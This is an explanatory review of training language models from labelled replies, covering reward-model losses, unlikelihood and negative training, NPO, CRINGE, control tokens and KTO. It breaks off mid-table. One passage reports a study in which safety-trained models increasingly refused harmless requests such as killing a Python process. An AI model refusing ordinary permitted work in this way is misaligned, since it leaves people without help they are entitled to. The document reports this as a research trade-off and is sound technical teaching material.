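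Suppose a checker marks all code three points lower, so it gives two replies to an essay prompt 8 and 7, and two replies to a coding prompt 5 and 4. Value regression trains the scorer to reproduce the three-point drop. If the scorer can't represent whether a prompt asks for code, it will fit the drop using other differences between the replies. It might learn to score short replies lower because the code happened to be short. Value-difference regression trains only on the difference within each prompt, which is 1 for both, so the drop cancels out before training begins.

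The theory confirms this for a finite set of candidate scorers. The error bound for value regression includes a term for the part of the reward that no candidate can represent, and this term remains even with unlimited data. The bound for value-difference regression has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case where value regression still chooses worse replies with a very large number of prompts, while value-difference regression almost certainly chooses the best ones.

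For linear scorers, which compute a weighted sum of a reply's features, neither value regression nor value-difference regression is always better. Subtracting rewards removes the nuisance, but it also removes anything that replies to the same prompt have in common. If only 2% of replies have a feature, only about 4% of random pairs differ in it, and value-difference regression has to learn the feature's weight from those pairs. Value regression can also learn the weight from the overall level of the rewards.

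An artificial experiment illustrates both effects. Lee and colleagues generated 200 prompts with eight sampled replies each, where a single feature determined which reply was best. For each prompt, 98% of the sampled replies had the same value of that feature. They measured regret, which is the reward of the best available reply minus the reward of the one the scorer picks. Without a nuisance, value regression had lower regret, but only by 0.004. As the nuisance grew, value-difference regression did better. Its regret was lower by 0.019 when the nuisance was half as large as the useful part of the reward, and by 0.249 when it was twice as large. However, when replies to the same prompt never differed in the feature, value regression was far better, by 0.84 without a nuisance.

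A developer who doesn't know which situation applies can mix the two losses. Lee and colleagues chose the mixture by measuring the difference loss on prompts left out of training. The result was close to the better of the two methods, except when replies never differed in the important feature, because the data then contained no difference that could reveal the mistake.

They also tested both methods on real language-model replies. They took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, mathematics, programming and summaries, and generated 1,000 replies to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The rewards came from three existing reward models. They trained linear scorers on the language model's internal representations of the replies to 800 of the prompts. The scorers then picked one of the 1,000 replies to each of the other 200 prompts.

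Value-difference regression had significantly lower regret with all three reward models when each training prompt had at least 64 scored replies. With 512 replies per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Ordinary preference data often has only two replies per prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how many replies each prompt has.

Their last experiment is closer to preference training. They scored individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems, then trained one scorer on the numerical values and another on which step was better, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Each scorer guided a search for answers to 100 new problems. With linear scorers, the search found 16 correct answers when the scorer was trained on preferences and 15 when it was trained on values. With small neural networks, it found 13 and 10. Differences of one and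 three problems from a single search run could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues' theory covers only numerical rewards and squared losses, and they leave the Bradley–Terry model with logistic losses for future work. They also say that researchers still need to check whether real rewards fit the assumption that the nuisance is the same for every reply to a prompt. A similar nuisance probably affects good-or-bad labels, since judges may be stricter on some prompts than on others.

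### Classifiers and Bradley–Terry scorers trained on the same judgements

A scorer that only has to pick the best reply doesn't need accurate preference probabilities because, as Sun and colleagues point out, any scorer that ranks the replies correctly will pick the same one. Instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss, they therefore propose splitting each pair and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a reply won its comparison. They use the predicted log-odds as the score.

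Pairwise labels give a scorer fewer comparisons per item than the Bradley–Terry model had in its original uses. In one public ranking of chatbots, people compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each reply usually appears in just one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its reward separately. The scorer therefore has to learn which features of replies go with winning and use them to score new replies.

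Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs. They used replies from six language models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used existing reward models instead of human judges so they could control how often the judgments were wrong. Each scorer then picked the best of 500 replies, and the same reward models measured the improvement.

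The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry scorers, including as the number of annotations rose from 5,000 to 40,000. They were also less affected by wrong labels when the share of these varied from 5% to 38%, a range that Sun and colleagues consider realistic for human annotators, though the Bradley–Terry scorers did better when less than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers' lead may not hold elsewhere, since single labels did slightly worse than pairs in the test by Han and colleagues.

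The experiment compares two losses on the same kind of information. The good and bad labels come from splitting pairs, so prompts A and B would again look identical, with the first reply to each labeled good 73% of the time. The classifier therefore learns how likely a reply is to win a comparison, not whether it is acceptable.

A fairer test of the information in each kind of judgement needs both kinds on the same replies. Wang and colleagues had both in HelpSteer2. They trained scorers on each kind, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies in which the scorer should score the better reply higher.

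| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the weighted Bradley–Terry loss | 93.7 |

Training on ratings worked at least as well as training on comparisons, even though RewardBench tests only comparisons. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to mean much. The plain Bradley–Terry loss may have done worse because it ignores how strongly annotators preferred one reply over the other. Using both ratings and comparisons gave the best result. But these ratings had five levels, and good-or-bad labels would have lost much of that detail.

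Labels on single replies can also be enough to pick a good reply. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a learner that sees prompts, several replies to each from a fixed model, and a correct accept-or-reject label on every reply. The learner must then pick an acceptable reply from a new set of candidates. If at least 20% of the model's replies are acceptable, 15 candidates are enough to include an acceptable one with 95% probability.

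Whether learning is possible depends on how varied the possible standards of acceptability are. Hanneke and colleagues consider lists of prompts, with two replies each, where for every way of choosing one reply per prompt, some possible standard accepts the chosen replies and rejects the others. If such lists exist at every length, knowing the right answer for some prompts doesn't help with the rest, and learning is impossible. If their length is limited, learning is possible.

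Their method uses the accept-or-reject labels to train a model that compares two replies, then runs a tournament among the candidates. So comparing replies is a good way to choose one, even when each label applies to a single reply. But the tournament always produces a winner, even when every candidate is unacceptable.

### Adding a fixed point to comparisons

Comparing replies to different prompts can reduce the ambiguity in pairs. The second reply to prompt A has a reward of 1 and the first reply to prompt B has a reward of −1, so judges comparing them would prefer the reply to prompt A 88% of the time. This comparison would link the two prompts' scales. With enough such links, only one unknown constant would remain for the whole dataset, instead of one for each prompt.

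Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts also produced better scorers for picking replies. The gain was largest when the two replies to the same prompt were similar in quality, because replies to different prompts tend to differ more, and judges make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. Two replies sampled at random from the same model were usually similar enough for comparisons across prompts to help.

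It is less clear that people could compare replies to different prompts. Reward models stood in for human judges, and they can score any reply to any prompt, whereas a person may have no idea whether a poem is better than a proof. If those reward models were trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, their scores for different prompts were not properly comparable either.

Judges can instead supply the fixed point directly, by labelling replies good, normal or bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores make it hard to set a trusted threshold for accepting replies, and adds these labels to preference pairs. Its scorer outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Training on a pair raises the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred reply is higher than one drawn for the other. If a reply has a label, training also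 moves its probabilities into the matching part of the scale. Training can also use pairs without these labels, so judges needn't label every reply.

Adding the labels barely changed the average score on four benchmarks. It fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and rose by 0.7 for the largest (72 billion). The researchers also computed an average without RewardBench, because its test data had leaked into training data. On that average, all four models improved by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Small changes would follow from the argument about constants if the benchmarks mainly test which reply is better, because a scorer can get every comparison right even with its threshold in the wrong place.

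## Raising the likelihood of good replies and lowering that of bad ones

A developer with replies labeled good or bad can train the policy on them directly, without first training a scorer. The oldest methods for doing this need neither pairs of replies nor a reference model, and they differ mainly in how they use the bad replies.

### Fine-tuning on the good replies only

The simplest option is to throw the bad replies away and fine-tune on the good ones with the usual loss, −log π(y | x). This makes some bad replies less likely too. At each position in a reply, the model computes a number for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

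p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If the good answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" begins with "Canberra", a training step raises that token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to its probability. "Sydney" becomes less likely, but so does "The", which could begin an equally good answer. A bad reply would have identified which of these alternatives was wrong. If the model gave only bad replies to a prompt, a developer who discards bad replies has nothing left to train on for that prompt.

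In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) compared training on safe replies with training on harmful ones. They fine-tuned Llama 7B, an early open model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 1,000 toxic prompts. One version was trained on a safe reply to each toxic prompt, written by a commercial chat model. Another was trained only on a harmful reply to each, with an unlikelihood penalty on that reply. The table gives the total number of harmful replies from each version to 518 toxic test prompts.

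| Toxic prompts in training | Trained on safe replies | Penalised for harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 |
| 500 | 27 | 13 |
| 300 | 50 | 12 |
| 100 | 80 | 55 |

The harmful replies were more useful at every size, although most of the difference came from one of the four test sets. With the larger Llama 13B and 100 toxic prompts, the two versions almost tied, at 75 and 74. The model itself produced the harmful replies after ordinary instruction training. This may explain why they were useful, since training then penalizes replies the model would actually write.

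Both versions also refused harmless requests more often as they became safer. One such request is "How to kill a Python process?", in which "kill" sounds dangerous. The version trained on harmful replies showed this trade-off even though its training data contained no refusals, so the refusals among the safe replies do not fully explain it.

### Negative training and the unlikelihood loss

The most direct way to use a bad reply is to reverse the sign of the usual loss and minimise log π(bad reply). He and Glass (2019) called this negative training in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. This loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a token that the model should not write.

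The two losses push on the bad token very differently. When the token's logit z changes, the softmax changes its probability at the rate dp/dz = p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives the slope of each loss:

negative training: d[log p]/dz = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

unlikelihood: d[−log(1 − p)]/dz = (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p

A training step lowers the bad token's logit by the learning rate times this slope.

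| Probability of the bad token | Push from negative training | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ordinary likelihood training has a slope of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push on a good token fades as p approaches 1. Negative training has the same slope with the opposite sign. It pushes only weakly on a bad token that the model is almost certain to write. As the token becomes less likely, the push grows to nearly full strength and stays there, even when the model has nearly stopped writing the token.

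Suppose a bad token has a probability of 0.01 and training takes 100 steps with a learning rate of 1, changing only that token's logit. The unlikelihood loss halves the probability to about 0.005, while negative training reduces it to less than 10⁻⁴⁵. The extra reduction has no practical value, since a token with a probability of 0.005 is already rare, but in a real network it changes weights that also produce all the model's other text.

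When a developer applies the unlikelihood loss to a whole reply at once, the penalty is close to zero from the start, as in the worked example in the first section. Welleck and colleagues therefore penalise individual tokens, whose probabilities are large enough to produce a meaningful penalty. But most tokens in a bad reply are usually harmless, as in "Sydney is the capital", where only the first word is wrong.

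He and Glass ran into this difficulty with negative training, which also acts on every token. They wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "i will kill you", and searched for inputs that made a small chatbot likely to produce them. In the model trained on Ubuntu support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the sentences before negative training and for none afterwards. For 500 similar sentences not used in training, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 2%. But common words such as "you" became less likely in ordinary text, because they appeared in so many of the malicious sentences.

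In another experiment, He and Glass penalised overused replies such as "I don't know". The models began to write long, ungrammatical sentences, apparently because every penalised reply ended with the token that marks the end of a reply, so the models learned not to stop. Reducing the penalty on that token to a tenth solved the problem, but removing the penalty altogether made replies extremely short. For the malicious sentences, He and Glass exempted the most common words from the penalty.

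### Early results with unlikelihood

Welleck and colleagues designed their loss to stop language models from repeating themselves, so their negative labels came from a rule rather than a judge. The rule penalised words that had already appeared and words that continued a repeated phrase. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. A perplexity of 25 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

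In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to labelled replies. They trained the model with the usual loss on replies consistent with an earlier line of dialogue, and penalised each token of replies that contradicted one.

Before this training, the model gave contradictions a lower perplexity than neutral lines (12.5 versus 36.7), probably because a contradiction repeats so many words from the earlier line. It gave the neutral line the better score in only 18% of tests. After training, it did so in 78%. The perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9, while that of neutral lines rose only to 39.4. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.9.

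The perplexity the model assigned to a reply depended on what the speaker had said earlier, so the model hadn't just learned to avoid certain words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running. It lowered the perplexity from 26.2 to 3.1 when Li and colleagues changed the earlier line so that the speaker did like running. The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's effect, since the original model had not trained on the labelled consistent lines either. The improvement was also smaller in full conversations, where the model's preference for neutral lines over contradictions rose from 36.8% to 69.8%.

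### How negative training can wreck a model

Unlearning researchers, who try to remove particular training text from a model, use the same loss as negative training but call it gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it often causes what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish. They attribute this to the slope of 1 − p, which keeps each step moving the model by roughly the same amount even after it has forgotten the text. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Garg and colleagues have since proved that gradient ascent drives logits in a transformer's feedforward layers towards infinity.

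Newer models have the same problem. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tested gradient ascent on Qwen-7B with four amounts of training. After the least training, the model still scored about 0.87 on planted test items, but after each of the other three amounts it scored 0 on all 360 test questions. The paper treats the zeros as a sign that the model had collapsed and draws no conclusion from them about what it had forgotten.

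Mixing in ordinary likelihood training helps keep fluent text likely, because the loss on that text rises when its likelihood falls, and training then raises the likelihood again. He and Glass found that they needed this term, and on the Ubuntu data a weight of 0.1 was enough. It doesn't always prevent collapse, though. When Zhang and colleagues tried to remove 1% of a dataset by gradient ascent, forgetting worked best at the sixth training step and then got much worse, with or without the ordinary loss. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

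The unlikelihood loss carries less risk of collapse because its gradient shrinks as the bad reply becomes less likely. Developers still combine it with ordinary training, since penalizing bad replies gives the model no examples of what it should write.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues fixed the runaway push by borrowing from DPO. They removed the preferred reply from its loss and kept the rejected one, which gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

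loss = (2/β) × log[1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β]

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, whereas log π has no lower limit. Its gradient is that of negative training multiplied by a weight of 2σ(implied reward). The weight starts at 1, so NPO at first behaves exactly like negative training. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.62 once the reply's log-probability has dropped by 8, and to about 0.013 once it has dropped by 50. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches negative training.

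Unlike the other losses in this section, NPO needs a reference model. This lets the strength of its push depend on how far a reply's likelihood has fallen from its starting value, so NPO works even on whole replies whose likelihood was always low. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic classifier, negative training moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

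Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, tried to make it forget some of them, and compared it with a model that had never seen those authors. When they tried to remove 10% of the data, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the rest made the model forget convincingly while keeping most of its other abilities. Giving the ordinary loss more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary loss preserved normal sentence patterns while NPO removed the specific facts.

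The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but got the facts wrong. This is a success in unlearning, where the aim is to imitate a model that never knew the answer, but it would not help a developer who penalised bad replies to get good ones.

### Where the removed probability goes

None of these penalties specifies what should replace the bad reply, so the softmax determines where the removed probability goes. Suppose the first column below shows the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to the question about Australia's capital, and a developer penalises "Sydney".

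| First token | Before | "Sydney" removed | One more step of negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Canberra | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The middle column assumes that only the logit of "Sydney" changes. The other tokens' probabilities then stay in the same proportions, each divided by 1 minus the old probability of "Sydney". *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) uses this calculation to argue that the second most likely token, often a synonym, becomes the most likely. In this example, the right answer also gains probability, but the model is now more likely to name another wrong city than it previously was to say "Sydney".

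In fact, a step of negative training also raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains most. The last column shows one further step with a learning rate of 1. "Canberra" falls from 0.20 to 0.13 although nobody labelled it bad. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows mathematically that it gets stronger as the penalised output becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole replies in reinforcement learning on a model's own failed attempts. An unlikelihood step would leave the middle column almost unchanged, because its effect on every logit shrinks with the probability of "Sydney".

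When training makes a whole reply less likely, the likeliest replacement is often a paraphrase. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that both gradient ascent and NPO initially raised the probability of likely replies close in meaning to the unwanted one. This seems to conflict with He and Glass's finding that the penalty spread to similar malicious sentences. Both effects are plausible, since similar sentences share much of the network's computation and so can be penalized together, but they can also gain probability that the unwanted reply loses. Adding paraphrases to the list of bad replies helped in He and Glass's chatbot, which was trained on film subtitles. The success rate for malicious sentences kept out of training fell from 36.6% to 12.2% with the original list, and to 6% with 2,000 added paraphrases.

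Lu and colleagues tried to penalise meaning directly. Models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Their semantic loss moves the average embedding of the model's predicted next tokens away from that of the harmful token, so it also discourages synonyms. With 100 toxic prompts, it reduced the total number of harmful replies to 5 for Llama 7B and 6 for Llama 13B, compared with 55 and 74 for the unlikelihood penalty.

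In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer, but models often answer "Madrid". The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, with several losses and tested it on new questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
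|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |

The unlikelihood loss taught the model to avoid the forbidden answer, which it did almost every time, but not what to write instead. Nearly half of the replacements were of the wrong kind, such as a non-city where a city was needed. The model's average score on four general tests hardly moved, from 78.0 to 77.95, so it hadn't collapsed.

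Fine-tuning on good answers had the opposite effect. The replacements were always of the right kind, but the model relied on a few favourites, which is a problem when a favourite is itself the forbidden answer. For example, a model that has learned to answer "Paris" will do so even when the question is about France. When the favourite was forbidden, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

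Yoon and colleagues' method enlarges the shift that the word "not" already causes in the model's logits until another answer becomes the most likely, then trains the model to match the result. The replacement therefore comes from what the model already knows. DPO kept the right kind of answer in only 42.8% of cases, even though its loss includes a preferred answer, so including a good reply is not enough if the loss doesn't keep its probability from falling.

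### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, had already used the model to suggest replacements. For each token in a bad reply, their method takes the model's k likeliest tokens, leaving out the bad one, and samples an alternative according to their probabilities. If s stands for a token's logit, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(s_bad − s_alternative)) = −log σ(s_alternative − s_bad)

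This is the pairwise loss from the first section applied to two tokens. The dataset doesn't need to contain pairs, because the model supplies the preferred token. Good replies still get the usual likelihood loss, and a weight sets the balance between the two losses.

The method pushes the bad token down with a strength of p_bad / (p_bad + p_alternative) and pushes the alternative up equally hard. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.6 and the method samples "Melbourne" at 0.3, the push is 0.67. The push fades once the bad token is much less likely than the alternative, which prevents the runaway of negative training. But with the probabilities in the table above and k set to 3, the method would choose "Melbourne" as the alternative three times out of four and "Canberra" once in five. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a model already good enough to offer reasonable alternatives.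 "Melbourne" is at least a city, whereas unlikelihood training didn't guarantee a replacement of the right kind in the negation experiment.

The loss was tested on toxic prompts, on contradictions and on about 22,000 conversations in which people had labelled a chatbot's replies good or bad. Trained classifiers judged safety and consistency. For the conversations, the score is F1, which measures word overlap with a human reply. In the iterated version, a classifier labels the trained model's new replies, and training starts again with those replies added to the data.

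| Training | Safe replies | Consistent replies | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

One round of CRINGE clearly beat unlikelihood on safety. The near-perfect score after iteration is less informative because the same classifier labelled the new replies and did the final scoring. However, CRINGE also did well when scored by a separate toxicity detector. In the dialogue task, which most resembles thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, CRINGE led unlikelihood by only 0.3 points. On topics absent from training, iterated CRINGE scored 17.8 and unlikelihood scored 18.5. The models were small, with 400 million parameters in the first two tests and 2.7 billion in the third.

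### Training with control tokens

A developer can also learn from bad replies without making them less likely. In control-token training, a marker for "good" or "bad" accompanies each prompt, and the model trains on every reply with the ordinary loss:

loss = −log π(y | x, label)

When people use the model, the developer always inserts the "good" marker. Adolphs and colleagues describe *Quark*, a 2022 version of this idea that sorts a model's own replies into reward levels and puts a token for the level in front of each one. Because nothing pushes a probability down, the method avoids both collapse and the problem of finding a replacement.

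The main weakness is that the model also learns to write bad replies. It separates them from good ones only to the extent that its output depends on the marker, and anyone who can insert the "bad" marker can request them.

The benefit is also limited. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when replies after the "good" marker follow the same distribution as the good replies in the dataset, which is also the target of fine-tuning on the good replies alone. If 80% of the replies to a prompt are good, the marker can make a good reply at most 1.25 times as likely as it was in the full dataset. When data is scarce, the bad replies can still help the model learn which features separate the two classes, but they don't change the target distribution.

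## Binary labels measured against a reference model: KTO and BCO

Negative preference optimization measures each bad reply against a reference model, so its gradient shrinks once the reply has become much less likely. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treat both good and bad replies in a similar way. Both methods compute an implied reward for each labelled reply, which is β times the change in the reply's log-probability since training began. They differ in the function that turns this reward into a loss and in the baseline they compare it with.

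### From prospect theory to the KTO loss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. In 1992 they fitted a formula to people's choices about gambles. For the median person, a gain of g dollars has a value of g^0.88, and a loss of the same size has a value of −2.25 × g^0.88. Winning $10 therefore has a value of 7.6, and losing $10 a value of −17.1. This stronger reaction to losses is called loss aversion.

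Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the idea to text by treating a reply's log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), as the amount gained or lost. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so they replaced the power curve with the logistic function σ, which also flattens in both directions. They also replaced the factor 2.25 with two weights that the developer can set, one for good replies and one for bad.

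They also needed a reference point. DPO can be seen as using the rejected reply, since its loss depends on how far the good reply's implied reward exceeds the rejected one's. A reply with a binary label has no such partner. KTO instead assumes that people compare a reply with everything the model might have written, and uses the average log-ratio over the policy's own replies. This average is the KL divergence from the first section, so z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref). The loss is then

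s = β × (log-ratio − z₀)

loss on a good reply = w_good × (1 − σ(s))

loss on a bad reply = w_bad × σ(s)

Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the curve describing how people value text is almost certainly different from the one for money, so the psychology is better seen as inspiration for the loss than as evidence for it.

Their explanation of z₀ is that a model can't make progress by raising a good reply's probability bluntly, because the divergence rises too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* works through a case small enough to check, a classifier with two possible outputs and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives the good output a probability p, then

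log-ratio − z₀ = (1 − p) × log[p / (1 − p)]

At p = 0.9, subtracting z₀ (0.37) from the log-ratio (0.59) leaves 0.22. At p = 0.99, only 0.05 is left. However, KTO treats z₀ as a constant when computing a training step, so the loss does not directly reward the model for keeping the divergence low. The reference point z₀ affects only how strongly the step raises or lowers a reply's probability, not which of the two it does.

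### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling many replies from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead shifts the replies in each batch by one place, so that every prompt meets the next prompt's reply. "What is the capital of Australia?" might go with "Thanks for staying late to fix the report." The estimate is

z₀ ≈ max(0, average log-ratio of the mismatched replies)

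If three mismatched replies have log-ratios of 1.4, −0.3 and 0.4, the estimate is their average, 0.5. If the signs are reversed, the average is −0.5 and the estimate is 0. The same estimate applies to every reply in the batch.

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate the KL divergence from mismatched prompts and replies, because the correctly matched replies are often deliberately good or bad examples with unusually large rewards. They clamp the estimate at zero because a true KL divergence can't be negative. This reduces the estimate's variance but biases it upwards. The estimate is also crude, because the policy would almost never produce a mismatched reply, such as answering a question about Australia by thanking someone for a report. Such replies barely count in the true divergence.

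If the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the same good replies, the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero, so Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing z₀ at 0 to save computation. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the guide to KTO in the TRL library, also describes a related loss that needs no estimate, for developers who believe their good replies are better than what the model normally writes.

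### Why extreme rewards stop contributing

The slope of the logistic function is σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)), so a training step pushes on a reply's log-probability with a strength of

weight × β × σ(s) × (1 − σ(s))

The push is upwards for a good reply and downwards for a bad one. The table compares this push with that of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is −log σ(s) for a good reply. Both columns leave out the common factors, β and the weight, and are calculated with β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0.

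| Change in a good reply's log-probability | s | Push from KTO | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +20 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both KTO and BCO stop raising the probability of a good reply that is already much more likely than under the reference model. When a good reply has become much less likely, BCO's cross-entropy loss pushes its probability up at nearly full strength, while KTO barely raises it.

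This can protect against wrong labels. Splitting pairs into single labels marked "Yes, if you open a window" as a good answer to the question about mixing bleach and ammonia. If the model learns from the rest of the data not to give dangerous advice, this reply's implied reward will fall, and its label will have less and less effect on training. But a correct label on an unusual reply that the model is slow to learn can lose its effect in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the gradient about five times as large for a reply that has lost 50 in log-probability.

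The protection also takes time to develop, because all implied rewards start at zero and wrong labels at first affect training as strongly as correct ones. It works only if the other examples then move the mislabeled reply's implied reward in the right direction.

That may fail when the labels have a consistent bias. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) used automatic tests to label both whole programs and the functions within them, then trained on these labels with a version of KTO. When they replaced the tests on functions with an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, its labels matched the tests for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on them gave worse results. The judge labelled nearly half of the working functions as bad, so there was no clear majority of correct labels to outweigh the errors.

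Labelling functions separately also reduces the problem, described in the previous section, that most of a bad reply is usually harmless. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs with both good and bad functions and replaced the bad ones with reference versions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of good functions repaired 1.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the test-based labels solved 12.7% of the problems on the difficult LiveCodeBench benchmark, compared with 11.6% with ordinary KTO.

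### Settings and class imbalance

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. The best rate for KTO was usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, because KTO's rewards tend to be smaller. Their advice differs somewhat from Hugging Face's.

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Usually at most 10⁻⁶ when β is 0.1 |
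| β | 0.1 in most cases | 0.1 by default |
| Replies processed together | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Replies per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Weighted good over weighted bad | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

The recommended learning rates differ by a factor of five. Nechnech and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for KTO and half that for DPO, which suggests starting with the lower figure. One sign that the rate is too high is that good replies lose implied reward along with bad ones, when ideally only the bad ones should. If the reference model is already well trained, the average for good replies may stay flat even in a healthy run.

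Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β of 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is very good. Hugging Face advises lowering the learning rate along with β. The table has two rows for batch size because a large update can combine many small batches. Training estimates z₀ separately from each small batch, so a batch of two replies gives a poor estimate however many batches the update combines.

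The weights are for datasets with many more labels of one kind. The rule is

1 ≤ (w_good × number of good replies) / (w_bad × number of bad replies) ≤ 1.5

With one good reply for every ten bad ones and w_bad set to 1, w_good should be between 10 and 15. In Meta's dataset, where 10% of replies had a heart, w_good would be between 9 and 13.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the rule by discarding 90% of the good replies from a dataset and setting w_good to 13.33. The Llama-7B model trained this way did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. A large weight only makes the model learn more from each remaining good reply, so it can't replace the variety of the missing ones.

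The range came from experiments in which a ratio of 4:3 worked best on three datasets of human preferences and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that scores on most benchmarks depend more on writing good answers than on avoiding bad ones. They suggest giving bad replies more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The recommended weights usually favour gains slightly over losses, the reverse of the loss aversion that inspired the method.

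### Changing parts of the KTO loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several variants of the loss to find out which parts of it matter. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's replies to another model's.

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
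|---|---|---|---|
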